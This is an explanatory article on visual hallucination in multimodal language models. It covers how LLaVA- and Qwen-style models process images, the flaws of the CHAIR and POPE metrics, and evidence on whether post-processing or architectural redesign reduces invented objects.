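# Can post-processing fix visual hallucination in multimodal language models?

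## How a multimodal model reads an image, and how its errors are counted

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini are well-known examples, but most published experiments use LLaVA and Qwen-VL, two model families whose weights anyone can download and examine. People use multimodal models to caption photographs, answer questions about pictures and guide robots. All of these models sometimes describe things that are not in the image, which researchers call visual hallucination.

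Many proposed remedies leave the trained model unchanged and alter only its input or output. Critics object that the fault lies in how developers build and train these models, so an outside fix merely covers it up. To judge that objection, readers need to know how a model processes an image. They also need to know how researchers count errors, because both of the usual counts can improve while the model gets no better at describing images.

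### From pixels to words

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a woman standing in a street with a bicycle and a small dog, and asks for a description. Qwen-VL, which *PhD* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses as its example of the mainstream design, receives the photograph as a square of 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into patches. Patch sizes differ between models. In the tests of the later Qwen2.5-VL in *Uncovering Grounding IDs* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2025), each patch measures 28 by 28 pixels. Patches of that size would divide the street photograph into 16 rows of 16, or 256 in all, and a dog 28 pixels wide would fit into one or two of them.

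A network called the vision encoder takes the grid of patches, along with each patch's position, and turns it into a grid of vectors, which are lists of numbers. The encoder usually comes from CLIP, a method that trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors.

The language model cannot use these vectors directly, because it takes vectors of the kind that represent words. A smaller network, the connector, converts them. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey, distinguishes two common types of connector. LLaVA has a projection layer, which transforms the encoder's vectors one by one. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 have a fixed set of trained "queries" that extract information from the encoder's output, so the number of queries sets the number of vectors produced. Both types produce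 visual tokens, each a vector of image information in the form the language model receives. A few designs have no separate encoder. Fuyu-8B, for example, projects the raw pixels of each patch straight into the language model.

From here on the machine is a text generator. The visual tokens and the tokens of the user's request form one sequence, and the language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next place in the answer. In the notation of Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*:

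$$p_\theta(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\mathrm{logit}_\theta(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $v$ is the image, $x$ the request, $y_{<t}$ the answer so far, $y_t$ the next token and $\theta$ the model's weights. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. If it wrongly adds the word "leash" to the description, every later word depends on it.

The formula also shows how hallucination can arise. The probability depends on the preceding words as well as the image, and some words follow others very often in any text. This expectation from text alone is called the language prior. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) give an early example in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. A captioning system described a picture as a plate of food with broccoli and a fork, but the picture contained no fork. A classifier that looked only at the image predicted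 bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while a language model that had only the preceding words ranked "fork" first.

A decoding rule picks each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to its probability. Yin and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 whether an image contained a cell phone. It did not, and the model gave "No" a probability of 91.2 percent and "Yes" 8.8 percent. Greedy decoding therefore always gives the right answer here, while sampling gives the wrong one about one time in eleven, with the same image and weights.

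Developers train the weights in several stages. They first train the encoder and the language model separately. They then usually freeze both and train only the connector, on pairs of images and captions from the web, until the language model can produce a sensible caption from the visual tokens. In instruction tuning, they train on examples that each combine an image, an instruction and a good response, and they often update the language model as well. Some developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes the model towards answers that people prefer.

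### What counts as a hallucination, and where a fix can act

A visual hallucination is a model's claim about an image that the image does not support. Bai and colleagues sort hallucinations into three kinds, illustrated by a model's description of one scene. The description includes "some benches and a fence" that do not exist, which is an object hallucination. It calls the blossoms pink when they are another colour, which is an attribute hallucination, a category that also covers wrong counts. It also says that people are standing around a woman and watching her, which is a relation hallucination because the people are there but are doing neither. Leaving something out is also a failure, but researchers mostly disregard omissions, reasoning that human judges mind an invented object more than a missing one, and this affects the measurements below.

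A model can make the same mistake about an image for two different reasons. A dog's leash may be so thin that the visual tokens contain no trace of it, so the information is lost. Or the tokens may contain the leash but the model ignores it when answering, so the information is unused. *Staying VIGILant* (2026), a paper on training models against hallucination, cites interpretability work in which the visual information often survives inside the model but the language prior suppresses it. How often each happens depends on architecture and training, but the distinction affects what a fix could achieve.

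Along the path from pixels to words, someone who wants fewer hallucinations can step in at five places:

- the image, for instance by drawing boxes, numbers or grid lines on it before the model receives it;
- the choice of words, by adjusting the scores or the rule for picking a token;
- the finished answer, by checking it against another program, such as an object detector, and rewriting it;
- the weights, by further training;
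- the design, for instance with a sharper encoder or a different connector.

"Post-processing" here means methods applied after training that leave the model's weights unchanged. These methods can act on the image, the choice of words or the finished answer. They include markers, even though a user draws them on the image before the model runs.

### CHAIR: invented objects in captions

Two measurements dominate this literature. The older one, from Rohrbach and colleagues, is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It comes in two versions, one per object and one per caption:

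$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Lower scores are better for both. A program computes them by searching each caption for the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. A list of synonyms maps "player" to "person", and a special rule keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The program checks each object against the labels for that image and against captions that people wrote for it. One of the 2018 systems wrote that a woman was talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench. There was no bench, so one of the three objects was wrong. This gives a $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ of 0.33, and the caption counts in full towards $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$.

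CHAIR counts only objects of the 80 kinds. In the "benches and a fence" example from Bai and colleagues, it would count the benches but not the fence. It does not count wrong colours or wrong relations.

Length is a more serious problem, because shortening a caption can lower its CHAIR scores without any improvement in the model. Suppose the street photograph contains six countable objects: a person, a bicycle, a dog, a car, a traffic light and a backpack. A model writes four sentences that mention the first five correctly and add a handbag and a bench, which are not there. Two of seven mentions are wrong, so $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ is 0.29 and the caption counts as containing a hallucination. If the same caption is cut off after its first sentence, "A woman stands with a bicycle and a dog," both scores drop to zero. The shorter description is less useful, because it covers three of the six objects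 instead of five.

Longer captions tend to contain more hallucinations. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, had LLaVA-1.5 describe the same 400 COCO images with answers limited to 64, 80 or 128 tokens. The share of captions containing a hallucinated object was 28, 37 and 51 percent, respectively. The wording of the request also matters, partly because it changes the caption's length. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked several models for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description", which most people would take to mean about the same. For mPLUG-Owl, the average caption grew to nearly three times its length, and $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$ rose from 25.4 to 76.8 percent.

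So CHAIR figures from different set-ups are a poor guide to which model is better. The captioning systems of 2018 hallucinated in 7.4 to 17.7 percent of their captions on the standard test images. LLaVA-1.5, a far more capable model, does so in 51.6 percent of its captions in the tests of Hasani and colleagues, and much of the difference is probably because it writes paragraphs while the old systems wrote a sentence. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for a detailed description and a limit of 512 tokens. A limit that generous stops most captions from being cut short, but it doesn't correct for a fix that makes the model write less.

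The remedy is to report how much of the image the caption covers. AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, does this with a score that *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026) defines as the fraction of the objects in the image that the answer mentions. Coverage can fall along with hallucination. Sandhu and colleagues report that a combination of light retraining and intervention during decoding cut $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$ from 0.37 to 0.23, but that the captions also shrank from 61 words to 30 and the share of real objects they mentioned fell from 0.78 to 0.70. They also show that shorter answers do not obviously account for the whole gain.

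*Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of two popular decoding methods, which lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on AMBER while coverage fell from 50.7 to 49.6 percent. That drop is small, and the paper proposes a competing method. Still, the paper's own method raised coverage to 53.7 percent while cutting the share of hallucinated responses from 33.7 to 21.6 percent, which is what one would hope to see from a real improvement.

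### POPE: yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues found CHAIR too sensitive to prompts and proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which asks a model questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The standard version asks six questions about each of 500 COCO images, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent, for a total of 3,000 questions at each of three difficulty levels. The levels differ in how the absent objects are chosen. "Random" objects can be anything that annotators did not label in the image, "popular" objects are the most frequent in the collection, and "adversarial" objects are those that most often appear with what is in the picture, such as a keyboard where there is a mouse. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a larger version with 27,000 questions about images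 from three collections.

There are four possible outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a "yes" to a present object, and a false positive (FP) is a "yes" to an absent one, in other words a hallucination. A true negative (TN) is a "no" to an absent object, and a false negative (FN) is a "no" to a present one. The scores follow:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

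$$\text{share of ``yes''} = \frac{TP+FP}{TP+TN+FP+FN}$$

$F_1$ is the main score. It combines precision, the fraction of "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the fraction of present objects that the model confirms.

Accuracy counts a missed object and an invented object as equally bad, so it can rise even when a model invents more objects. For example, a hypothetical model answers 100 questions, half of them about present objects, and cautiously says "yes" only 40 times. Adding a small constant to the score of the word "yes" then flips 16 borderline answers from "no" to "yes". Because the model was too cautious, 11 of these answers concern objects that are present, while the other 5 concern objects that are not.

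| | Cautious model | Same model, pushed towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Present, answer "yes" (TP) | 35 | 46 |
| Absent, answer "yes" (FP) | 5 | 10 |
| Present, answer "no" (FN) | 15 | 4 |
| Absent, answer "no" (TN) | 45 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 86% |
| F1 | 77.8% | 86.8% |
| Share of "yes" | 40% | 56% |

On a hallucination benchmark, accuracy rises by six points and F1 by nine, even though the number of hallucinations doubles. If the model had started out too inclined to answer "yes", the same push toward "yes" would have lowered its accuracy.

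Yin and colleagues found this pattern in real results for contrastive decoding, which runs the model a second time on a degraded input and subtracts the result from its normal scores. On POPE's random COCO questions, the best-known such method raised LLaVA-1.5's share of "yes" answers from 39.2 to 46.4 percent and its accuracy from 87.1 to 88.6 percent. On adversarial questions about another image collection, GQA, where the model already answered "yes" 54.0 percent of the time, the method raised that share to 63.3 percent and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 percent. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt produced gains of a similar size.

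F1 can also mislead, because a model that answers "yes" to everything has perfect recall and a precision of one half, which gives an F1 of 66.7 percent. In the first POPE experiments, MultiModal-GPT did this on the popular and adversarial questions, and LLaVA came close, answering "yes" to 99.1 percent of the adversarial ones. An F1 in the high sixties is therefore almost uninformative. This also weakens one of the arguments that Li and colleagues give for their benchmark. They found that LLaVA's F1 barely changed when they rephrased the question in four ways, whereas its CHAIR score varied widely between prompts. But a model that answers "yes" to nearly everything has an F1 close to 67 percent however the question is phrased.

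Their check on whether a model's POPE answers match its captions is more convincing. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, while MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 and mentioned 5.

The answer key also has errors. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people re-examine all 500 images. Of the questions whose official answer is "yes", 9.3 percent had the wrong answer (a scooter labeled as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli) and 13.8 percent were ambiguous. For the official "no" answers, the figures were 1.7 and 4.3 percent. Since each type makes up half the test, roughly one question in seven has a wrong or doubtful answer. A wrong "yes" is a particular problem here because it rewards a model for confirming an object that is not there. With corrected labels, the top model in the average ranking dropped to tenth and the twelfth rose to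 second. A gain of a point or two on the original POPE could therefore come from errors in the key. The benchmark also has little room left to show improvement, since many models score above 90 percent on both present and absent objects.

Liu and colleagues add that POPE picks its absent objects from word statistics, without regard to the picture. An image of a person may lead to a question about a car even if nothing in the scene resembles one, and such questions are easy. Like CHAIR, POPE covers only objects, so it would miss even a large improvement in how a model handles colours or spatial relations.

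### The inference in dispute

The case against post-processing is that visual hallucination comes from the model's design and training, so only a change to the design or training can remove it.

The premise is well supported but incomplete. Liu and colleagues trace hallucination to three structural factors: encoders that miss fine detail, imperfectly matched visual and textual features, and language models that fall back on what they learned from text when the image contradicts it. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a shared internal structure behind object hallucination in five models, one that appears to develop during training. For language models in general, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes faults of this origin as "baked into" the model and often the hardest to address. But Bai and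 colleagues, and later *ReactBench* (2026), list inference as a source alongside data, model and training, because attention to the image declines as an answer gets longer. Inference also mattered in the cell phone question, where the rule for picking a token determined whether the answer was right.

The other side points to results such as those of Hasani and colleagues, who drew symbols and grid lines on images and repeated the symbols in the prompt. The share of GPT-4o's captions with a hallucinated object fell from 29.2 to 23.2 percent. GPT-4o is a closed model, so they could not have changed its weights.

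Even if the premise were entirely true, the conclusion would not follow. Short sight comes from the shape of the eye, yet spectacles correct it without changing that shape. The inference also has to assume that nothing applied from outside can make up for the fault, which is true for some pairs of fault and fix. If the visual tokens contain no trace of the leash, adjusting word scores will not recover it, though an enlarged crop of the image or a separate detector might. If the tokens do contain the leash but the language prior outweighs it, adjusting the scores could in principle be enough.

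The answer also depends on which of at least three meanings people give "fix": reducing errors, eliminating them, or removing their cause. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) says that existing inference-time methods cannot sufficiently eliminate hallucinations, then reports that its own inference-time method reduces them by up to 53 percent. These claims are consistent because the criticism of older methods is based on a standard close to elimination, while the new result is a reduction. Retraining does not automatically eliminate errors either. In an experiment by Sandhu and colleagues, 26.5 percent of captions still contained a hallucinated object with the retrained weights alone.

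The third meaning needs no experiment, because post-processing by definition leaves the weights unchanged. Whatever in the weights produces the errors is still there, and the errors can return as soon as someone removes the markers or switches off the decoding rule. Critics who say post-processing is not a fix in this sense are right, however well the markers work. Experiments can still show how many errors a fix removes, which kinds it removes, how much coverage it loses and how much time it adds.

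## What the architecture contributes, and what changing it does

The architecture that critics blame is a chain of three networks, an encoder, a connector and a language model. The connector and the language model each receive image information only from the network before them, so details can be lost along the way. A better encoder can prevent that loss, but it doesn't help when the language model receives a detail and fails to use it.

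### What no later step can recover

Imagine two photographs of the street scene that differ only in whether the dog is on a thin leash, and an encoder that turns both into exactly the same visual tokens. The language model receives the same input either way, so it reports a leash with the same probability, $p$, for both photographs. It is right with probability $p$ when there is a leash and $1-p$ when there is none. On a test with equal numbers of each, its expected accuracy is

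$$\tfrac12\,p + \tfrac12\,(1-p) = \tfrac12$$

whatever $p$ is. A new decoding rule can change $p$, and so can further training of the language model, but neither can lift the accuracy above one half. Outside a balanced test the model may appear to do better. If four in five dogs in street photographs are on a leash, a model that always reports one is right 80 percent of the time, and it invents a leash for every dog that has none.

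Information theory states the general rule as the data-processing inequality. Let $X$ be a fact about the image, $T$ the visual tokens and $Y$ the answer. If $Y$ depends on $X$ only through $T$, then

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;T)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. In the leash example $I(X;T)$ is zero, so the answer can't carry any information about the leash.

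The rule holds only while everything passes through the same tokens. If someone crops the photograph around the dog, enlarges the crop and feeds it in as well, the encoder produces new tokens, $T'$, in which the leash may cover several patches. The ceiling becomes $I(X;T,T')$, which can be higher. An object detector that works on the original pixels can also raise it. The original ceiling therefore applies to any method that reuses the old tokens, including further training of the language model alone, but not to methods that go back to the image, even if they are post-processing.

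Real encoders can give visibly different images nearly the same encoding. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search that found 150 such pairs. CLIP encodes the two images in each pair almost identically (a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the same direction), while DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without any text, places them far apart (below 0.6). The pairs were used to create 300 simple questions about visible differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7 percent of the questions correctly. Guessing would get both questions in a pair right 25 percent of the time, and of the models available in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP, tended to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7 across nine kinds.

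But those pairs are similar, not identical, so the inequality doesn't show that the difference between the two images is lost. It may survive in the tokens in a form that the language model fails to pick up.

### How often the information survives

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Encoded but Unused*. They asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. For each wrong answer, they looked for the right one in the visual tokens as they passed through the language model. The visual tokens come before the question in the sequence and cannot draw on it, so whatever they contain comes from the image.

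The probe is a small classifier trained to detect a fact from another network's internal vectors. The test for "red" passes the visual tokens that cover the traffic light through the language model's output layer, which ranks every word in the vocabulary, and checks whether "red" ranks above the other colours. It does this at every layer, and the classifier combines the results. A second probe looks for evidence of the object itself. Together, the probes scored an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

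The probes found the needed evidence in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's. Since a probe can also be right by luck, the researchers worked out a lower bound. Let $u$ be the true share of errors with unused information and $m$ the share in which the probes find nothing. Let $q$ be the share in which they find nothing once the researchers have added visual noise to the object. If the probes come up empty at least as often on truly missing information as on noisy objects, then $m \ge (1-u)\,q$, and therefore

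$$u \ge 1 - \frac{m}{q}$$

This gives at least 77.5 percent for LLaVA and 61.0 percent for Qwen. The assumption is plausible because moderate noise preserves some of the information, but nobody can check it directly.

These are large shares of a narrow class of error. Every question was about an attribute of an object that was in the picture, so the figures do not cover invented objects. The probes' task was also easier than the model's, since they received the object's location and a short list of possible answers. Information that a classifier can extract under those conditions may be harder for a language model to use.

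In a follow-up experiment, the researchers increased the weight the language model gave to visual tokens inside the correct region. This corrected 25.2 percent of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12 percent of the others. The difference supports the distinction between lost and unused information. But about three quarters of the errors with supposedly usable evidence remained, even with the extra weight on the correct region, and the rates don't show how many correct answers the same change would make wrong.

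The evidence on invented objects is less detailed but supports the same conclusion. *NoLan* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder alone on questions from POPE's random set where the full model had hallucinated, and found that it could detect with high accuracy whether the object was present. *Revisit What You See* (2025) reports that objects in the image keep a high probability even when a model writes an invented one. One reason information goes unused may be that the model has no word for it. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), models compared shapes and faces much better when they could name them, even where their internal vectors contained the information the task required.

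### Testing the parts one at a time

In *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested each component of LLaVA separately to find the source of object hallucination.

To test the language model, they replaced the image with a written list of its objects and asked POPE's questions. The smaller LLaVA (7 billion parameters) went from 85.1 to 99.7 percent on the adversarial questions. They concluded that the language model is faithful when it gets correct information, and that the main fault must lie in the encoder or the connector.

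That is a stronger claim than the test supports. With the list in the prompt, the model only has to find the word "dog" to answer "Is there a dog?" The test never puts visual tokens in conflict with a language prior, where unused information would show up. On questions about relations, such as whether the dog is standing on the table, a full written description lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 67.6 to 63.2 percent but raised the 13-billion-parameter version's from 56.4 to 84.3 percent.

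Jing and colleagues tested the encoder by giving CLIP an image and two sentences, one naming an object in the image and one naming an object that wasn't, and checking which sentence it matched to the image. CLIP chose correctly 83.3 percent of the time on POPE's random objects, but only about 60 percent of the time on attributes and relations, not far above chance. They took this as evidence of hallucination inside the encoder. But they also noticed that the larger LLaVA scored 91.3 percent on the random objects, even though it uses the same encoder. By the data-processing inequality, LLaVA can't get more information about the image than the encoder's output contains, so unless it was guessing well from the text alone, the matching test must understate what that output contains. This helps explain how *NoLan* could reach the opposite conclusion about CLIP.

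Simple classifiers sorted images into categories almost as well from the connector's output as from its input. Their scores fell from 72.0 to 70.8 percent on the largest of three image collections. But the connector's output had almost no similarity to the language model's vectors for a matching caption (a cosine of 0.03 to 0.06). Jing and colleagues interpret this as poor alignment between pictures and words. The low similarity is weak evidence of a fault, because a language model can learn to use vectors that don't resemble its vectors for words.

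Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic view of connectors in *Lost in Embeddings*. They tested whether each image keeps the same nearest neighbours after the connector transforms it. About half of the neighbours changed in LLaVA and Idefics2, and nearly 90 percent changed in Qwen2.5-VL. However, changed neighbours do not necessarily mean lost information. When the researchers used the vectors to search for photographs of the same bird species, LLaVA's connector made the search worse, but Qwen's raised the share of searches with a correct match in the top five from 11.7 to 26.4 percent.

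Their second method is more useful for fine detail. They trained a network to rebuild the encoder's output from the connector's, patch by patch. When LLaVA misread a number in a photograph, the patches that the network rebuilt worst included several containing the answer. A connector can evidently preserve a broad category such as "bird" while blurring a digit, and a test on broad categories would miss that loss.

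Jing and colleagues then repaired the parts they had blamed. For the encoder, they trained CLIP further on captions that GPT-4 had altered by adding absent objects or removing real ones. As a less resource-intensive alternative, they left CLIP unchanged and added descriptions of small marked regions to LLaVA's instruction tuning. For the connector, they added a training stage that pulls each image's vectors towards those of its caption. The table gives accuracy in percent for the smaller LLaVA. The last column covers questions that require world knowledge, such as recognising a famous building.

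| | POPE, adversarial | Attributes | Relations | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 85.1 | 64.7 | 67.6 | 78.4 |
| Retrained encoder | 85.9 | 67.7 | 67.0 | 77.6 |
| Region descriptions | 85.5 | 69.0 | 69.8 | 76.5 |
| Aligned connector | 84.6 | 64.3 | 69.6 | 83.9 |

None of the repairs changed the score on POPE's adversarial questions by as much as a point, and errors in the benchmark's answer key could produce a larger change. The clearest gain on visual detail, 4.3 points on attributes, came from new training data with the encoder unchanged. If the encoder and connector were the main cause of invented objects, repairing them should have helped more, though these repairs may have been too weak.

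### Comparing seven design choices

*What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead compares many finished large vision-language models (LVLMs) on seven aspects of design. Three are the language model's size, structure and training. Two are the vision encoder and how the model processes the encoder's output. The other two are how much of the model is trained on paired images and text, and the quality of those data.

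The benchmark avoids one of POPE's weaknesses. It pairs each photograph with a version altered by an image generator so that the right answer to a question changes, and a model scores only if it answers correctly for both. Random guessing scores 25 percent, and answering "yes" to everything scores zero. Some pairs test for objects that usually appear together, and others for objects that look alike. Selected comparisons follow, with the percentage of pairs answered correctly before and after each change.

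| Change | Model | Objects that co-occur | Objects that look alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model from 7 to 13 billion parameters | LLaVA-1.6 | 61.0 → 62.4 | 71.8 → 71.8 |
| Encoder with higher resolution | LLaVA-1.5 | 33.7 → 34.9 | 44.6 → 47.7 |
| Full fine-tuning after pretraining | mPLUG-Owl | 6.8 → 27.2 | 17.8 → 33.3 |
| Higher resolution and better instruction data | LLaVA-1.5 → 1.6 | 34.9 → 61.0 | 47.7 → 71.8 |

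He and colleagues conclude that hallucination "fundamentally stems from how the model architecture is designed", but their figures fit an explanation based on training at least as well. In these examples, a larger language model and a sharper encoder brought gains of zero to three points, while changes that involved more or better training brought gains of 15 to 26. The paper counts training method and data quality as architecture. That is a matter of definition, but a critic who wants to know whether to redesign a model or retrain it needs to see the effects of each separately.

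The comparisons also rarely isolate one factor. GLM-4.5 scored highest, at 85.4 percent of pairs, and the paper credits its deep, narrow network and a module for locating objects. But GLM-4.5 surely differs from its rivals in training data and much else. The same LLaVA-1.3 scores appear as the improved result in two comparisons, one to show the effect of higher resolution and the other to show the effect of a new language model with fuller training. Increasing the size of the language model also had inconsistent effects. InstructBLIP gained more than 11 points on both kinds of pair, while BLIP-2 lost 12 points on look-alikes.

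The benchmark includes another 100 questions that nobody could answer from the picture, such as the name of a car's owner. A panel of language models scored each answer for how much uncertainty it expressed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 70 out of 100, although it got only 60 percent of the image pairs right. GLM-4.5 scored 49. Seeing accurately and expressing uncertainty seem to be fairly separate abilities.

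### Why longer answers contain more inventions

A yes-or-no test requires only one word from the model, but in a long description the model also has to build on its own text, and hallucinations become more common, as the caption tests of Sandhu and colleagues showed. A popular explanation is that the model gradually stops attending to the image. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model weighs all earlier tokens when it computes the next one. As the text grows, the visual tokens compete with more words for that weight.

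Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tested whether length itself causes hallucination. They had three models caption 500 COCO photographs and recorded how far into each caption the invented objects appeared. Then they cropped the photographs to the central third. In a separate test, they kept the whole photograph but added two sentences describing it to the prompt and asked the model for other details. Both changes made invented objects appear earlier.

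The inventions did not stay near the end, as they should have if the number of words were the cause. Zheng and colleagues argue that the model tries to give a complete description without repeating itself, and starts to invent objects when it runs out of things it can recognise. Cropping leaves fewer objects to mention, and the added sentences use up the easy ones. The inventions were also far from random. When the researchers worded the request for a description of the same photograph in five different ways, about 70 percent of the invented objects appeared in more than one answer.

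The same study gives a direct test of the "stop looking" idea. If the idea were right, the share of attention on the image when the model writes an object's name should help distinguish real objects from invented ones. This measure had an AUROC of 0.45 for LLaVA-1.5, slightly worse than chance, 0.57 for Qwen-VL and 0.64 for MiniGPT-4. How late the object appeared in the caption was a better predictor for all three, with an AUROC of about 0.71. The pattern of attention worked best for LLaVA. Invented objects in the same caption tended to have similar, scattered patterns, while attention for real objects concentrated on the right regions.

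Zheng and colleagues used this to build a method that leaves the weights unchanged. It adds the words "There is also" to a finished caption, which makes the model name one more object, often one that isn't in the image. The method then finds objects in the caption with an attention pattern similar to that object's, and adds others that the model mentions when asked to imagine what lies outside the frame. It makes all of these objects less probable when the model writes the caption again. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 52.2 to 41.6 percent. The captions stayed about 100 words long and covered 80.1 percent of the real objects, compared with 80.3 percent before, so the improvement didn't come from the model writing less.

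Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, explain why earlier researchers had found that real objects receive more attention. Attention to the image falls as a caption goes on, for real and invented objects alike, and real objects tend to come early. An average over the whole caption mixes up the two effects. Some made-up attention values show how:

| | Early in the caption | Late in the caption | Average |
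|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects (80% early, 20% late) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Invented objects (20% early, 80% late) | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Zohrabi and colleagues found that invented objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions of COCO photographs received less attention on average than real ones, but as much or more at most positions in the caption. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Repetition also distorts the average, because a model attends more to the image when it first mentions an object, and captions repeat real objects more often than invented ones. Among first mentions at the same position, the difference largely disappeared.

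Attention is still informative if it isn't averaged across heads, the many attention units in each layer of a language model that work in parallel and pick up different things. A detector that used each head's attention separately, along with the model's confidence and the object's position and repetition, reached an AUROC of 0.935. Without the attention data, its AUROC fell to 0.828.

The detector also helps remove hallucinations. Zohrabi and colleagues marked the suspect objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions and had GPT-5 delete them, which cut the share of captions with an invented object from 51.6 to 17.6 percent. The F1 score stayed at about 75. Removing so many invented objects must have raised precision, so the editing must have removed some real objects too. The researchers trained and tested the detector on the same collection of photographs and object labels, so it might do less well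 on unfamiliar images. Even so, the rate fell by about two thirds, far more than with any of the architectural repairs to LLaVA.

The evidence supports only a fairly modest version of the "stop looking" claim. A model does attend less to the image as its answer grows, and that may well contribute to errors in long descriptions. But invented words do not typically result from a momentary drop in attention to the image. A model can even attend to the right part of the image and still give the wrong answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) describes models whose deeper layers pick out the relevant evidence while the output follows a familiar association, as when a model read the brand name "Logitech" and supplied a "nano receiver". A fix that simply increases attention to the whole image therefore targets only part of the problem.

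### Reordering the visual tokens

Some weaknesses do follow from a specific design choice, and those are the best candidates for redesign. One example comes from the way language models keep track of word order. Most use rotary position encoding, which rotates each token's vectors by an angle that depends on its place in the sequence. When the model compares the token at place $i$ with one at place $j$, the score

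$$\frac{q_i^{\top} R_{\,j-i}\, k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

depends on the distance between them through the rotation $R_{j-i}$. (Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the vectors that the model compares and $d$ is their length.) The score tends to shrink with distance. That suits text, where nearby words usually matter more, but it makes little sense for pictures. LLaVA-1.5 lines up its 576 visual tokens row by row, like lines of print, and puts the question after them, so the top left corner of the image is hundreds of places away from the question and the bottom right corner is next to it.

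Xing, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* that the distance between image tokens and the question affects how well a model detects objects. They cut objects out of photographs, pasted them at different places on a template and asked a model whether the object was there. The model gave 1,013 correct answers for objects in the top left corner and more than 1,500 for some places near the bottom. A second model, trained with the image tokens in reverse order, did better near the top. Distance can't be the only cause, since the first model also did poorly along the very bottom edge, but the reversal is hard to explain without it.

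Their redesign numbers the image tokens in concentric squares, from the border to the centre, and gives all the tokens in a square the same position. A 24-by-24 grid then needs only 12 positions instead of 576, so no part of the image is far from the question. They also changed the attention rule so that central tokens draw on those around them. The model has to learn the new arrangement, so they repeated both the connector training and the instruction tuning.

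On POPE's COCO questions, the redesigned LLaVA averaged 86.9 percent and the original 81.4, an apparent gain of 5.5 points. But Xing and colleagues took the original's score from another paper. In tests by Jing and colleagues, the same original model averaged 86.4 percent, which would reduce the gain to half a point. Different decoding rules may explain the discrepancy.

The results on captions are a better guide. With greedy decoding and a high length limit, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 46.2 to 43.0 percent, a difference of 16 captions on 500 photographs. Length and coverage hardly changed. With a limit of 64 tokens, the share fell from 21.0 to 18.2 percent. The redesign appears to remove a real defect without reducing detail, but that defect caused only a small part of the hallucinations.

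### Stronger encoders, second encoders and no encoder

Making CLIP bigger has not been enough to stop it missing visual details. *Eyes Wide Shut?* tested ten CLIP-type encoders on nine kinds of visual detail, including direction, counting and viewpoint, and found that size and extra training data helped clearly with only two: colour and appearance, and the state an object is in. The largest encoder, with 5 billion parameters, matched 33.3 percent of the test pairs correctly, while one with less than 1 billion matched 39.3 percent. Raising the resolution made little difference or made results worse.

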